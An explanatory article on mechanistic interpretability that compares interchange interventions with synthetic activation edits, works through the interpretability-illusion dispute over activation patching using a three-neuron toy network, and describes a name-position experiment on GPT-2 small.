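# Interchange Interventions from Real Inputs and Synthetic Activation Edits: Which Counterfactual States of a Neural Network Are Realistic?

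## Copied values, constructed values and mixed states

Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out what computations a trained neural network carries out and where in the network they happen. Its main experimental tool is the intervention, in which a researcher runs the network on an input, overwrites some of its internal numbers partway through, lets the remaining computation proceed, and looks at how the output changes. Intervention is needed to find out whether the network uses a piece of information, because reading the internal numbers can show only that the information is present.

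In an *interchange intervention*, which many papers call activation patching, the researcher replaces some of a network's activations with values copied from a run of the same network on another real input. In a *synthetic edit*, the researcher constructs the new values, for instance by adding noise or using an average. In both cases, if the output changes as a hypothesis predicts, the researcher concludes that the overwritten part probably does the job the hypothesis gives it. This conclusion follows only if the altered network is still working in something like its normal way. In *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) call the realism of the altered states a fundamental assumption of the method, and add that researchers often leave it untested. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, require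 slightly less, that the network could plausibly be in the altered state.

The intervention copies a value that the network produced, but not most of the other values the network produced alongside it. The copied value therefore may not meet this condition, even though it seems to meet it automatically.

### The parts of a transformer

Most of these experiments use transformers, the kind of network behind current language models. The example here is GPT-2 small, a 12-layer transformer that interpretability researchers have studied heavily. It splits its input text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns each token a vector of 768 numbers. That vector is the start of the *residual stream* at the token's position. Each layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back in, so the stream at any depth is the sum of the initial vector and all the layers' contributions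 so far. These contributions come from attention heads, which move information from one position to another, and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, which work on each position separately. After the last layer, the network turns the stream at the final position into a score, called a *logit*, for every possible next token. Researchers often track the difference between two logits, such as the logit for "Paris" minus the logit for "Rome".

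An *activation* is the vector of numbers that a part of the network produces on a given input. A *component* is any part we choose to single out, such as an attention head, an MLP layer, or the residual stream at one token position.

An MLP layer first multiplies its input by a matrix to get a longer vector (3,072 numbers in GPT-2 small) and applies a nonlinear function to each entry. The resulting entries are the layer's hidden activations, or neurons. A second matrix, the *down-projection* W_out, turns the 3,072 numbers back into 768, which the layer adds to the stream. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) point out in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that the hidden activations can influence the output only through W_out. A matrix that maps 3,072 dimensions to 768 must send at least 2,304 independent directions to zero. These directions span its *nullspace*, and a change along any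 of them has no effect downstream. The directions at right angles to the nullspace form the *rowspace*, and changes along them do change the layer's output.

### Swapping a component, swapping a direction

Makelov and colleagues explain the interchange intervention with two prompts. The first is "The Eiffel Tower is in", which a capable model completes with "Paris". The second is "The Colosseum is in", for which the answer is "Rome". To ask whether some component helps the model recall where a landmark stands, the researcher

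1. runs the model on the Eiffel Tower prompt and stores the component's activation;
2. runs it on the Colosseum prompt, but overwrites the component's activation with the stored one;
3. lets all later layers compute as usual from the result.

If the model now answers "Paris", the component seems to matter for the recall. The researcher alters the model's run on the Colosseum prompt, the *base input*, using values copied from its run on the Eiffel Tower prompt, the *source input*. The *patched state* is the complete activation after the intervention, including both copied and unchanged values.

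This procedure is a *full-component swap*: the whole activation of the component goes across. There are reasons to want something finer. A single MLP layer carries many pieces of information at once, and a good deal of evidence suggests that networks represent features as directions in activation space, directions that need not line up with individual neurons. A *subspace swap* replaces only what the activation holds along chosen directions and leaves the rest at its base value. For one direction, given by a vector v of length 1, the formula is

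patched = base + (p_source − p_base) · v

where p_source and p_base are the projections of the two activations onto v, that is, the amount of v that each contains. The difference in the bracket is a single number. Adding that much of v to the base activation brings its projection on v exactly to the source's value, and every direction at right angles to v keeps the value it had. If v encodes a yes-or-no feature on which the two prompts differ, the swap should flip the feature and do nothing else.

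Researchers usually don't know v in advance, but *distributed alignment search* (DAS) can find it by gradient descent. The researcher first writes down a hypothesis as a small algorithm with named intermediate variables. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, train GPT-2 small to add three numbers, and one of their hypotheses is that the model first computes X + Y and then adds Z. Suppose the base input is 2 + 3 + 4 and the source input is 5 + 1 + 7. Under this hypothesis, replacing the base run's intermediate sum with the source run's (5 + 1 = 6) while Z stays 4 should give 10, which becomes the training label for this pair. DAS starts with an arbitrary rotation of activation space, swaps the first k rotated dimensions from source to base, compares the model's output with the label, and adjusts the rotation to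 reduce the error. The model's weights stay frozen. After training on many pairs, the k directions are the ones whose swap best produces the predicted behaviour. In this basic form, the objective depends only on outputs and has no term for how the patched state compares with states that real inputs produce.

Researchers usually score the result by *interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA), the share of interventions after which the network gives the answer that the hypothesis predicts. In the addition example, an output of 10 counts as a success. An output of 9 would mean that the swap had changed nothing, and an output of 13 would mean that it had carried over the source's whole answer along with the intermediate sum. IIA is computed on pairs held out from DAS training, so a high value shows that the directions also control the behaviour on new inputs, but not how they control it.

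### Constructed values, and the case for copying

Synthetic edits take many forms. The crudest is to add random noise to an activation. Zero replacement sets a component's activation to zero, and mean replacement sets it to its average over a dataset. A mean-difference edit takes the difference between the average activations under two conditions and adds it to the activation of a new input. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks an activation down into a few active features out of many and rebuilds the activation from them. Researchers edit with it by changing the strength of a feature and writing in the rebuilt activation. In a probe-guided concept edit, they train a simple classifier (the probe) to detect a concept from the activation, then shift the activation until the probe's output changes. The sizes of the changes vary widely. Grant and colleagues mention experiments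 that multiply a feature's value by as much as fifteen.

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger et al., 2025) places activation patching, DAS, sparse autoencoders and steering in the same formal theory as interchange interventions. But as Pîslar and colleagues observe, that theory does not determine which interventions a researcher should evaluate. The preference for copied values therefore needs a separate argument, and the literature contains two.

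One argument for copying values from real inputs concerns what the values mean, and Pîslar and colleagues trace it to a 2021 paper by Geiger and others. The source input and the hypothesised algorithm together determine what a copied value should represent. For example, an intermediate value from the run on 5 + 1 + 7 should represent 6. A vector of random numbers has no such meaning, so the hypothesis gives no basis for predicting what should happen when somebody writes it into the network.

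The other argument concerns distributions, meaning the range of values that a network ordinarily takes on. The AI safety organisation Redwood Research published an influential early statement of it, *Causal Scrubbing*, in December 2022. Causal scrubbing tests a hypothesis about a network by making every replacement of activations that the hypothesis permits, throughout the network. If the hypothesis is right, the network should perform about as well as before. For example, if one part of the network is hypothesised to check only whether the first number in the input is greater than 3, then the inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4) are equivalent for that part, and its activation on one can replace its activation on the other. Parts that are unimportant under the hypothesis get their activations from a random input.

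Redwood Research argue for replacing a module's activations with those from a random other input, rather than with zero or the mean. They take the claim that a module doesn't matter to mean that its activations carry no information relevant to the task. It can't mean that the network never uses the activations, because overwriting them with enormous numbers would wreck almost any network. Activations from a random other input test the intended claim because they have all the usual properties of that module's activations except the connection to the current input. Zero and mean replacement, according to Redwood, push the network off its distribution, affect performance unpredictably and remove variation that later parts may rely on. A mean can be off-distribution because, for example, the average of points spread evenly around a ring is the centre of the ring, where there are no points.

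Zhang and Nanda (2023) test a similar complaint about noise in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*. In activation patching, the researcher corrupts a prompt, then copies activations back in from the intact prompt, one component at a time, to see which of them restores the answer. Zhang and Nanda compare corrupting the prompt by adding strong Gaussian noise to the vectors of the key tokens with swapping those tokens for similar ones, such as the Eiffel Tower for the Colosseum. On factual recall in GPT-2 XL, where they restore a window of several adjacent MLP layers at a time, the noise method shows a clear peak around layer 16, which hardly stands out with token replacement. Across the window sizes they try, the peak is two to five times higher under noise.

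A second task, indirect object identification, shows more clearly why the methods disagree. The model has to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with the right name, here "Mary". Earlier work had found a group of attention heads in GPT-2 small, the Name Movers, that attend to a name from the last position and copy it to the output. Zhang and Nanda find that these heads give the right name an average of 0.58 of their attention across 500 intact prompts. When the second "John" is replaced with "Mary", the attention pattern is the same with the names swapped, as it should be, because the altered sentence is an ordinary one whose answer is "John". Under noise, the attention splits, with 0.26 on one name and 0.21 on the other. They then restore the intact activations of the S-Inhibition Heads, an earlier group that largely determines what the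 Name Movers do. On a scale where 0 is the corrupted run and 1 the intact one, this brings the logit difference back to 1.04 after token replacement, but only to 0.49 after noise. Noise seems both to remove information and to disrupt the components that would have processed it.

The paper calls this evidence tentative and does not claim that results obtained with noise are illusory. On some arithmetic tasks in another model, GPT-J, token replacement gave sharper peaks than noise. The paper still recommends using real counterfactual prompts whenever possible, arguing that these are in-distribution and so induce in-distribution activations. Copying values from real inputs has since become a standard basis for comparing methods. According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), both tracks of the competition's benchmark, one for finding circuits and one for finding variables,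 rely on setting components to the values they would take under a counterfactual input.

Each of the two prompts in an interchange intervention produces ordinary activations in its own run. However, the measurement comes from a third run, which combines values from the first two. That third run corresponds to no prompt, so its activations are not necessarily ordinary.

### Real parts in an unreal whole

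A patched state has *componentwise realism* if each of its parts, taken alone, has a value that occurs on some real input. It has *joint realism* if the state as a whole resembles states that real inputs produce. The *data manifold* is the region of activation space that real inputs reach, and a state outside it is *off-manifold*, or *divergent*. Copying secures componentwise realism, at least for the copied parts, and the hope was that it would also secure joint realism.

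Causal scrubbing shows how easily copied values can produce a mixed state. Liu and Chen describe it as a method that resamples activations to keep its tests on-distribution, while Grant and colleagues list it among the methods that deliberately introduce divergent states. Both descriptions are fair, because the network has really produced each resampled activation, but a single scrubbed run may combine activations from many inputs. Even the small diagram Redwood Research use to introduce the idea combines activations from three. As a partial safeguard, they take all the supposedly unimportant values that feed into the same node from the same random input, so those values are consistent with one another.

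Grant and colleagues give a minimal example of the difficulty. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, and the real activations for some class of inputs fill a disc of radius r centred at (0, 0). Copying the first coordinate from a source activation at (r, 0) and keeping the second from a base activation at (0, r) gives (r, r). This point is r√2 from the centre, about 41% further out than the edge of the disc. Each coordinate comes from a real activation, but the two never occur together, because a real activation in this class whose first coordinate is r must have 0 as its second. In general, the result falls outside the disc whenever the squares of the copied and retained coordinates sum to more than r².

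Whether a swap leaves the disc depends on the pair of activations and on which coordinate is copied. With the same two activations, copying the second coordinate instead of the first gives (0, 0), the centre of the disc. If the real activations are spread evenly over the disc and the source and base are drawn at random, the share of swaps that land outside is 1/2 − 4/π², or about 9.5%, by integration. The paper's claim is that some swaps must leave the disc if one tries enough of them, which is compatible with most swaps staying inside. Swaps fail more often when the coordinates are correlated. If the disc is squashed into a thin ellipse along the diagonal, so that the two coordinates rise and fall together, a swap between a randomly chosen pair will usually land outside the ellipse.

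The problem never arises for a set of activations that is closed under swapping, meaning that any exchange of coordinates between two members gives another member. Grant and colleagues prove that a set has this property exactly when it contains every combination of the values that its coordinates take individually. If the set contains every combination, a swap can only produce one of them. Conversely, if the set is closed, we can build any combination by starting with a member that has the right first coordinate, then swapping in the second coordinate from a member that has the right second value, and so on. Each swap gives another member of the set, so the final combination is also in the set.

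If the set is also convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points, then each coordinate must range over an unbroken interval, and the set is a box with sides parallel to the axes. Balls, ellipsoids and tilted boxes are therefore not closed under swapping. The main text of the paper states that the problem affects all shapes other than axis-aligned boxes, which is a little too strong. The proof in the appendix needs convexity to conclude that the set is a box. A rectangular grid of separate points is not a box, but it is still closed under swapping because it contains every combination of its coordinate values.

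Requiring copied values to occur together in real inputs is a demanding condition. Suppose a network has one direction that tracks the city a text is about and another that tracks the country. If Paris always appears with France in the data and Rome with Italy, then swapping only the city creates a state for Rome in France, even though each value comes from a real input. This is not necessarily a defect of the experiment, because a researcher who wants to know which direction the answer depends on has to change one without the other, and no real input does that.

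The axes in the theorem are whichever directions the researcher swaps. For DAS these are rotated directions, not individual neurons. In a simplified version of a two-dimensional example from Makelov and colleagues, the source activation is (1, 0), the base activation is (−1, 0), and the swap is along the diagonal direction v = (1, 1)/√2. The formula gives (0, 1). This patched state has the source's value along the diagonal and the base's value at right angles to it. Yet it is orthogonal to both real activations, and its second coordinate is 1, whereas theirs is 0. Componentwise realism therefore depends on the directions along which one checks it, and a state can be realistic along the swapped directions but unrealistic for individual neurons. If later layers respond to the second coordinate, the swap may activate a dormant pathway, one that real inputs leave inactive.

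### What a realistic swap can locate

A full-component swap copies the entire activation of an attention head or an MLP layer, so the copied vector is one that the network has produced. But it is still a partial swap of the residual stream, because the mismatch is now between the copied vector and the rest of the run. When the network adds a copied MLP output to the residual stream, that stream still comes from the base prompt. Later layers therefore receive the base stream plus the difference between the source's MLP output and the base's, which has the same form as the subspace formula.

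Copying the whole stream at one position has a similar drawback. If the Eiffel Tower's stream replaces the Colosseum's at the last token of the landmark's name, halfway up the network, the vector at that position is entirely real. But the streams at the following tokens, "is" and "in", may already have picked up information about the Colosseum in the lower layers. If so, the attention heads above will read information about both landmarks.

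Replacing the residual stream at every position of a layer (with prompts of equal length, so that the positions correspond) removes the mismatch. The later layers' entire input then comes from a single real run, so joint realism is perfect. But those layers also compute exactly what they did in the source run, and the model outputs "Paris". The same happens at any layer, and an untrained network with random weights would reproduce its source output just as faithfully. Because the result is certain in advance, it doesn't help locate information in the network.

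Pîslar and colleagues encounter a similar problem in their addition experiment. They test the hypothesis that the model first computes X + Y, and another in which a single variable holds the sum of all three numbers and the output repeats it. The second hypothesis reaches perfect IIA at every layer, while the first is only partly accurate between layers 4 and 11, where the addition takes place. They swap only 256 directions in a layer's activations, which span six token positions of 768 numbers each, but this is enough to carry over everything that determines the answer. They call the full-sum model trivial, and argue that in general a hypothesis without internal structure will look faithful because it contains nothing that could turn out false.

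Realistic states are also easy to produce at the bottom of the network. Overwriting a token's vector before the first layer amounts to running the model on an edited prompt, so the resulting state is realistic if the edited prompt is an ordinary sentence. But this intervention shows only that the word matters to the answer, which was already clear for landmarks and names.

The informative experiments lie between these extremes. To attribute an answer to one layer, position or direction, the researcher has to hold the others at their base values, which may not fit the copied ones. Avoiding every such mismatch would mean giving up localisation. A mismatch matters when later layers respond to the unfamiliar combination. A divergence in the nullspace of W_out, for example, is harmless because it never reaches those layers. Checking that each copied component is realistic on its own does not show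 whether later layers will respond to the combination.

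## A three-neuron network in which two different swaps give the same answer

The later layers of GPT-2 have so many inputs that it is hard to see how they respond to an unfamiliar combination. Makelov and colleagues illustrate the problem with a network small enough to work out by hand. It takes a single number x, multiplies it by the weights (1, 0, 1) to get three hidden units, and combines these with the output weights (0, 2, 1). The hidden state is therefore (x, 0, x), and the output is

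0 · x + 2 · 0 + 1 · x = x

The network is linear throughout and copies its input, x, to its output. The first unit holds x, but its output weight is zero, so changing that unit has no effect on the output. The second unit has the largest output weight but is zero on every input. The third unit holds x and passes it to the output, so it is the obvious place to say the network represents its input.

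Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5, with hidden states (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Swapping the third unit gives the hidden state (1, 0, 5) and the correct output, 5.

The direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 mixes the first two units and leaves out the third. The source's projection on v is 5/√2 and the base's is 1/√2, so swapping along v adds (4/√2)v to the base state, which raises each of the first two units by 2. The patched state is (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 · 2 + 1 = 5.

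The two swaps agree for all inputs. With base x and source x′, the second swap gives ((x + x′)/2, (x′ − x)/2, x), and the output is (x′ − x) + x = x′. Both directions therefore have an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%, and testing on more held-out data would not distinguish them. But the second swap leaves the third unit unchanged, at the base value of 1.

### Variation from one direction, effect from another

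A swap along a direction changes the output as intended only if the two inputs differ along that direction and the output depends on it. Makelov and colleagues observe that a single direction can get these two properties from unrelated sources.

One source is a *causally disconnected* direction, along which no change affects the output. The other is a *dormant* direction, which the paper defines as one along which swapping values between real inputs almost never changes the output much, but setting a value that real inputs don't produce would. In the simplest case, all real inputs have the same projection on the dormant direction.

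Let d be a disconnected direction and m a dormant one, both of length 1 and at right angles to each other. Mix them at an angle α:

v = d cos α + m sin α

Let δ be the difference between the source's and the base's projections on d. The two inputs don't differ along m, so their difference along v is δ cos α. The swap adds this amount of v to the base activation:

δ cos α · v = (δ cos² α) d + (δ cos α sin α) m

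The first term has no effect on the output because d is disconnected. The second changes the output by moving the activation along m to a value that real inputs don't produce. A swap along d or m alone doesn't change the output, and the swap along m doesn't change the activation either.

The movement along m is largest at α = 45°, where cos α sin α peaks and the movement equals δ/2. Makelov and colleagues prove this as a lemma, which is why their illusory direction mixes the two ingredients equally. In the toy network δ is 4, so the swap adds 2 to the second unit, and that unit's output weight of 2 turns this into a change of 4 in the output, exactly the difference between the two inputs. With an output weight of 1, the same swap would have given an output of only 3. With a weight of 3 it would have given 7, but a method that searches over directions, such as DAS, could adjust the angle to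 bring the output back to 5.

Swapping the first two units together gives (5, 0, 1) and leaves the output at 1, so the plane they span is dormant by the paper's definition. Yet a swap along one line in that plane changes the output from 1 to 5. Makelov and colleagues report a similar contrast in GPT-2 small between swapping a whole MLP layer and swapping along one direction inside it.

*Parasite Features* (2026) describes a broader class of cases, in which the varying direction may encode a real feature that the task doesn't use. These cases require only that the direction that distinguishes the inputs be causally unrelated to the direction that steers the output. Orthogonality is one sign that the two are unrelated, and knowledge of the subject matter can supply others, such as the independence of number and gender.

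### The nullspace test

Makelov and colleagues propose two checks for the problem in an MLP layer. Both split the direction v into v_null, its projection onto the nullspace of the down-projection W_out, and v_row, the remainder, which lies in the rowspace. The main check repeats the swap along v_row alone. If v_row is dormant, the effect should largely disappear, which points to an illusion. An effect that stays about the same is evidence against one. The second check compares how much real activations vary along each part, since most of the variation in an illusory direction should be along v_null.

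Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that this test can reject perfectly good explanations. The reply comes from the group that developed DAS, and one of its authors, Atticus Geiger, is also a co-author of the conference version of Makelov and colleagues' paper. Its argument uses the toy network:

1. The third unit is a faithful direction, as Makelov and colleagues themselves hold.
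2. Under their test, a direction is illusory if the swap loses most of its effect once the nullspace part is gone.
3. The third unit's direction, (0, 0, 1), has a large nullspace part. The output weights are (0, 2, 1), so the rowspace is the line through that vector, and the split is v_null = (0, −0.4, 0.8) and v_row = (0, 0.4, 0.2).
4. Intervening with v_row alone leaves only 20% of the effect. For base 1 and source 5, the output is 1.8 where the full swap gives 5.
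5. The test therefore classifies a faithful direction as illusory.

Wu and colleagues argue more generally that a network's activations vary in some directions and not in others, and that there is no reason to expect this variation to avoid the nullspace of the computation that follows. They therefore see overlap with the nullspace as an ordinary feature of the geometry of representations. They agree that cases like the one in the MLP layer will be common, but reject the word "illusion" for them.

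The third premise is correct. The fourth depends on the length of a vector, which can be checked by direct calculation. (Unless attributed, the figures from here to the end of this subsection are in neither paper.) The swap formula brings the projection to the source's value only if the vector has length 1. For a vector of length s, the formula multiplies by that length twice, once in measuring the difference and once in adding it back, so it makes s² times the change that a true swap along the same line would make. The vector (0, 0.4, 0.2) has a squared length of 0.2, which is why the formula makes only 20% of that change.

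Rescaling v_row to length 1 gives (0, 2, 1)/√5. The source and base differ by 4/√5 along this direction, so the swap adds (0, 1.6, 0.8) to the base state. The resulting state is (1, 1.6, 1.8), with output 3.2 + 1.8 = 5. The swap still produces the whole effect, and the third unit passes the test.

The supposedly illusory direction also passes this test. The rowspace has only one dimension, so the direction's rowspace part lies on the same line, and rescaling it gives the same vector and the same output of 5. Any direction that isn't entirely in the nullspace would pass. Without rescaling, (1, 1, 0)/√2 keeps 40% of its effect and the third unit keeps 20%, so the test favours the direction it was supposed to expose.

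Rescaling both parts, as Makelov and colleagues' code does, reduces the difference between the full swap and the rowspace swap from 3.2 to zero. A footnote in the reply acknowledges this rescaling but says it would make the illusory effect even larger. The footnote may rest on the reply's formula for the difference between the swaps, which contains v_null and v_row as factors. Rescaling both raises the product in the formula from 3.2 to 8, but that product equals the difference only if v_null and v_row add up to v, and after rescaling they no longer do.

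The second check doesn't help either. Real activations spread twice as widely along the nullspace part of the third unit as along its rowspace part, but only about 1.2 times as widely for (1, 1, 0)/√2, the direction built to be an illusion. By this measure, the third unit looks more illusory than that direction.

The test does fail in the toy network, though not in the way Wu and colleagues describe. Both directions pass because the test's split doesn't match the split between the disconnected unit and the dormant one. The rowspace direction (0, 2, 1)/√5 includes some of the third unit and varies with every input, so it isn't dormant. This failure may not carry over to GPT-2 small, where the rowspace of W_out can have up to 768 dimensions and two directions can have quite different rowspace parts.

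### Both patched states leave the data manifold

On realism, Wu and colleagues argue that understanding how the network computes means studying variation along the data manifold, which they call the *data-induced submanifold*. In the toy network, this manifold is the line of states (t, 0, t). They also argue that interchange interventions operate on it "by construction".

That is true of the states the values come from, since (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5) are both on the line, but the patched states (1, 0, 5) and (3, 2, 1) are off it. The nearest point on the line to (1, 0, 5) is (3, 0, 3), at distance √8 ≈ 2.83. The nearest point to (3, 2, 1) is (2, 0, 2), at distance √6 ≈ 2.45. The "illusory" swap therefore ends up closer to the data manifold than the "faithful" one. The table adds two more directions whose swaps also produce the source's answer, with all values calculated directly from the swap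 formula.

| Direction of the swap | Patched state | Output | Distance from the line (t, 0, t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1), the third unit | (1, 0, 5) | 5 | 2.83 |
| (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 | 2.45 |
| (0, 2, 1)/√5, the rowspace | (1, 1.6, 1.8) | 5 | 1.70 |
| (1, 0, 1)/√2, the line itself | (5, 0, 5) | 5 | 0 |

Only the last of these swaps keeps the hidden state on the line, because it replaces the entire state with the source's. As with a swap of the whole residual stream, we therefore cannot use it to tell which part of the state carries the signal. Every other swap along a single direction either moves the state off the line or leaves it unchanged. So interchange interventions are not guaranteed to stay on the data manifold.

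The two disputed states are unrealistic in different ways. In (1, 0, 5), each unit has a value that it takes on some real input, but no real input produces the combination. In (3, 2, 1), the second unit is at 2, although it is 0 on every real input. Componentwise realism, which checks each unit separately, therefore favors (1, 0, 5), as Makelov and colleagues want, while distance from the line favors (3, 2, 1).

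Another way to avoid unrealistic states is to choose subspaces that are nearly independent. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) does this and argues that it avoids the illusion. The split behind the illusion has very high mutual information, meaning that you can infer a great deal about the value in one part from the value in the other. If the parts are nearly independent, their values can be recombined fairly freely without leaving the distribution. In the toy network, however, this standard would also rule out swapping the third unit, because the first unit's value can be worked out from the third's.

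### Reading the network as x − x + x

Componentwise realism favours the third unit only as long as the units are the right axes. Wu and colleagues point out that the same network can be written in other coordinates. Keep the third unit and replace the first two with their normalised sum and difference, along (1, 1, 0)/√2 and (−1, 1, 0)/√2. On input x these new coordinates have the values x/√2 and −x/√2, and both have an output weight of √2. The output is then

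x − x + x = x

In this description, the network holds two positive copies of its input and one negative copy. For base 1 and source 5, swapping the first positive copy gives 5 − 1 + 1 = 5, and swapping the second gives 1 − 1 + 5 = 5. Swapping the negative copy gives 1 − 5 + 1 = −3. The direction that looked illusory is one of two places where the network represents x, and its effect is normally invisible because the negative copy cancels it. Wu and colleagues treat this as an example of multiple causal abstractions, in which more than one high-level description fits the same network under a given set of interventions.

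Makelov and colleagues recognise this reading and take the rotation further in an appendix. They keep (1, 1, 0)/√2 as the first axis and choose the other two to suit it:

- along (1, 1, 0)/√2, the activation is x/√2 and the output weight is √2, so this axis carries the whole signal;
- along (−1, 1, −2)/√6, the activation varies with x but the output weight is 0, so this axis is disconnected;
- along (−1, 1, 1)/√3, the activation is always 0 but the output weight is √3, so this axis is dormant.

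The original third unit has no component along the first of these axes. It is a mixture of the other two, with weights of about −0.82 and 0.58, so by the paper's recipe it is now the illusory direction. Patching it gives the state (1, 0, 5), which has a value of 4/√3 along the dormant axis, where real inputs always give 0, and this accounts for the entire change in the output. The state (3, 2, 1) still has the value 0 there. Along the other two axes it has the source's value and the base's value, so each of its components now occurs on real inputs, which in the original axes was true of (1, 0, 5) instead.

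Distance doesn't change under rotation, so (3, 2, 1) remains the nearer state. But the network's behaviour gives no reason to prefer one set of axes over the other. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote, where they call the distinction between faithful, disconnected and dormant directions artificial in this example.

For real models, they still prefer the view that the layer takes no part in the task to the view that it contains two strong signals that cancel. They acknowledge that cancellation occurs between whole components, as when some attention heads counteract others, and that explanations in terms of components don't automatically take precedence over explanations in terms of subspaces. But they argue that strong features whose contributions almost exactly cancel are unlikely to be common within a layer. They also expect to find such a subspace in any MLP layer between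 two components that communicate through the residual stream, even if the layer's weights are random. Known circuits use few of a model's components, so it would be surprising if all of those layers were really involved.

The argument from improbability is weaker than it looks, because the cancellation in the toy network doesn't require a coincidence. The activity of the first two units, (x, 0), is orthogonal to the weights applied to them, (0, 2), so their contribution is zero. Rotating the axes by 45° splits that zero into x and −x, and a rotation can do the same wherever nonzero activity is orthogonal to nonzero weights. For the same reason, though, being able to write the output as x − x + x is not evidence that training produced two copies of the signal and a third to cancel one of them. The argument from random weights doesn't have this weakness, because an untrained layer can't have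 learned to represent anything.

### Where the component ends

The labels no longer depend on the rotation once there is a reason not to mix certain units. In the cases that Makelov and colleagues find in real models, the signal's normal route and the illusory direction are in different components, so a rotation that exchanged their roles would have to mix, for example, residual stream activations with MLP activations. The toy network matches these cases if we treat its first two units as an MLP layer and the third as a connection that bypasses it.

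Direct calculation then gives the result that Makelov and colleagues intended. The output weights of the two-unit layer are (0, 2), so its nullspace is the first unit and its rowspace is the second. The rowspace part of (1, 1)/√2, rescaled to length 1, is the second unit. A swap along it leaves the output at 1, so the whole effect disappears and the test identifies the illusion. The third unit, treated as a separate component, has no nullspace and passes the test. The network is the same as before, and the researcher has changed only the boundary within which they calculate the nullspace.

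A more recent criterion depends on the boundary in the same way. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, compare the effect of a learned direction with the effect of copying the whole state at the same site, and call the learned effect *inflated* if it is larger. They prove that the effects of orthogonal parts add up to the effect of the whole, to a first approximation. In a linear network the sum is exact. A part can therefore exceed the whole only if the remainder changes the output in the opposite direction. If the site is the two-unit layer, the swap along (1, 1)/√2 changes the output by +4, the swap at right angles to it changes it by −4, and swapping both changes it by 0, so the first effect is inflated. If the site includes all three units, copying the whole state changes the output by 4, and the same direction is not inflated.

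Tanyel and Ayvaz's result also helps explain which directions a search will find. Many directions in the toy network give an output of exactly 5. By direct calculation, the strongest single direction takes the output to about 9.3, and its effect is more than twice that of copying the whole state. A search that keeps rewarding larger effects would select that direction over any in the table. Tanyel and Ayvaz find the same in language models, where DAS trained with cross-entropy, a standard loss for predicting the right token, usually exceeds the whole-state effect. Training DAS to match that effect removes most of the excess.

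Wu and colleagues can still claim that geometry alone doesn't make the third unit the true representation of x. They are also right that real activations may vary in directions that later computation ignores, and that this isn't suspicious. But their 20% figure does not show that the nullspace test rejects faithful directions, and their defence that swaps stay on the data manifold fails for both disputed swaps.

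Makelov and colleagues can claim that a swap may produce exactly the predicted output by giving a unit a value it never has on real inputs, and that accuracy scores won't reveal this. To call the result an illusion, they also need the premise that the component they are examining is a meaningful unit of the network. They support this premise with evidence that attention heads do most of the manipulation of text in the prompt, while MLP layers recall facts and common word pairs. That evidence comes from trained language models, so the toy network can't strengthen or weaken it.

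## Name position in GPT-2 Small: one swap in an MLP layer, one in the residual stream

A trained transformer already has the boundary that the toy network lacked, because an MLP layer and the residual stream that bypasses it are separate parts of the architecture. Makelov and colleagues looked for the illusion in GPT-2 Small, on the indirect object identification task that Zhang and Nanda also used. Other researchers had already worked out which components solve this task, so Makelov and colleagues could compare a learned direction with those components. They ran DAS on the hidden activations of an MLP layer that seems to play no part in the task, and on the residual stream just after that layer. Both searches found a direction whose swap pushes the model towards the predicted answer. In the residual stream, the push seems to come from the signal the model ordinarily uses, whereas in the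 MLP layer most of it seems to come from a hidden pathway.

### How the model keeps track of the two names

The right answer in this task is the name that appears only once. It can come first, as in "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to", or second, as in "Then, John and Mary went to the store. John gave a book to".

Both sides of the dispute rely on a 2023 analysis of this task by Wang and colleagues. In their account, the model finds the two names, detects which one is repeated and predicts the other. Four S-Inhibition heads, in layers 7 and 8 (numbered from 0 to 11), write a signal into the residual stream at the last token. The signal mainly indicates whether the repeated name is in the first or second position, and it steers the Name Mover heads, in layers 9 to 11, away from that position and towards the other name.

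Name position is therefore a yes-or-no feature, and a single direction could plausibly encode it. The MLP in layer 8 lies between the last S-Inhibition heads and the first Name Movers, but Wang and colleagues found it contributes little to the task. The signal can bypass it through the residual stream.

### An answer that neither prompt produces

DAS learns one direction in the 3,072 hidden activations of the layer 8 MLP and another in the 768 numbers of the residual stream after layer 8, both at the last token. The training pairs include prompts with the same two names and prompts with four different names. For each pair, one name is the correct answer if the model takes name position from the source input. Training adjusts the direction to maximize that name's logit relative to the other's. The objective has no target value, so a larger effect always counts as better.

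The dataset has 216 names, 144 objects, 75 places and three sentence templates. Makelov and colleagues train on half of the words and two of the templates, and test on the other half and the third template. On the test prompts, GPT-2 small predicts the right name about 91% of the time and prefers it to the repeated name about 99% of the time. (Occasionally some third word beats both.)

The test swaps use pairs of prompts that differ only in the order of the two names. Suppose the source prompt begins with "Mary and John" and the base prompt begins with "John and Mary". The right answer to both is "Mary". In the source run, the signal steers the Name Movers to the first name. Copying the signal into the base run should steer them to the first name there too, which is "John". A successful swap therefore makes the model answer "John", which it does on neither prompt without the swap.

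In the patched run, the Name Movers attend to the first name even though it is the repeated one, which shouldn't happen when the model does the task correctly. Swapping the entire residual vector at the last token has the same result, because the names at the earlier positions still come from the base prompt. Every fully successful swap in this experiment therefore lacks joint realism across the whole network, including the swaps that Makelov and colleagues consider faithful. So the faithful direction can't be distinguished from the illusory one by whether it leaves the network in a state some prompt would produce.

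### The measurements

The main measure is the *fractional logit difference decrease* (FLDD):

FLDD = 1 − (logit difference after the swap) / (logit difference before the swap)

The logit difference is the right name's logit minus the repeated name's logit. It averages about 3.3 on the test prompts, or odds of about 27 to 1 for the right name. An FLDD of 0% means that the swap left the logit difference unchanged, and 100% means that the two names have equal logits after the swap. Above 100%, the repeated name has the higher logit, as the hypothesis predicts. A negative value means that the swap increased the logit difference in favor of the right name.

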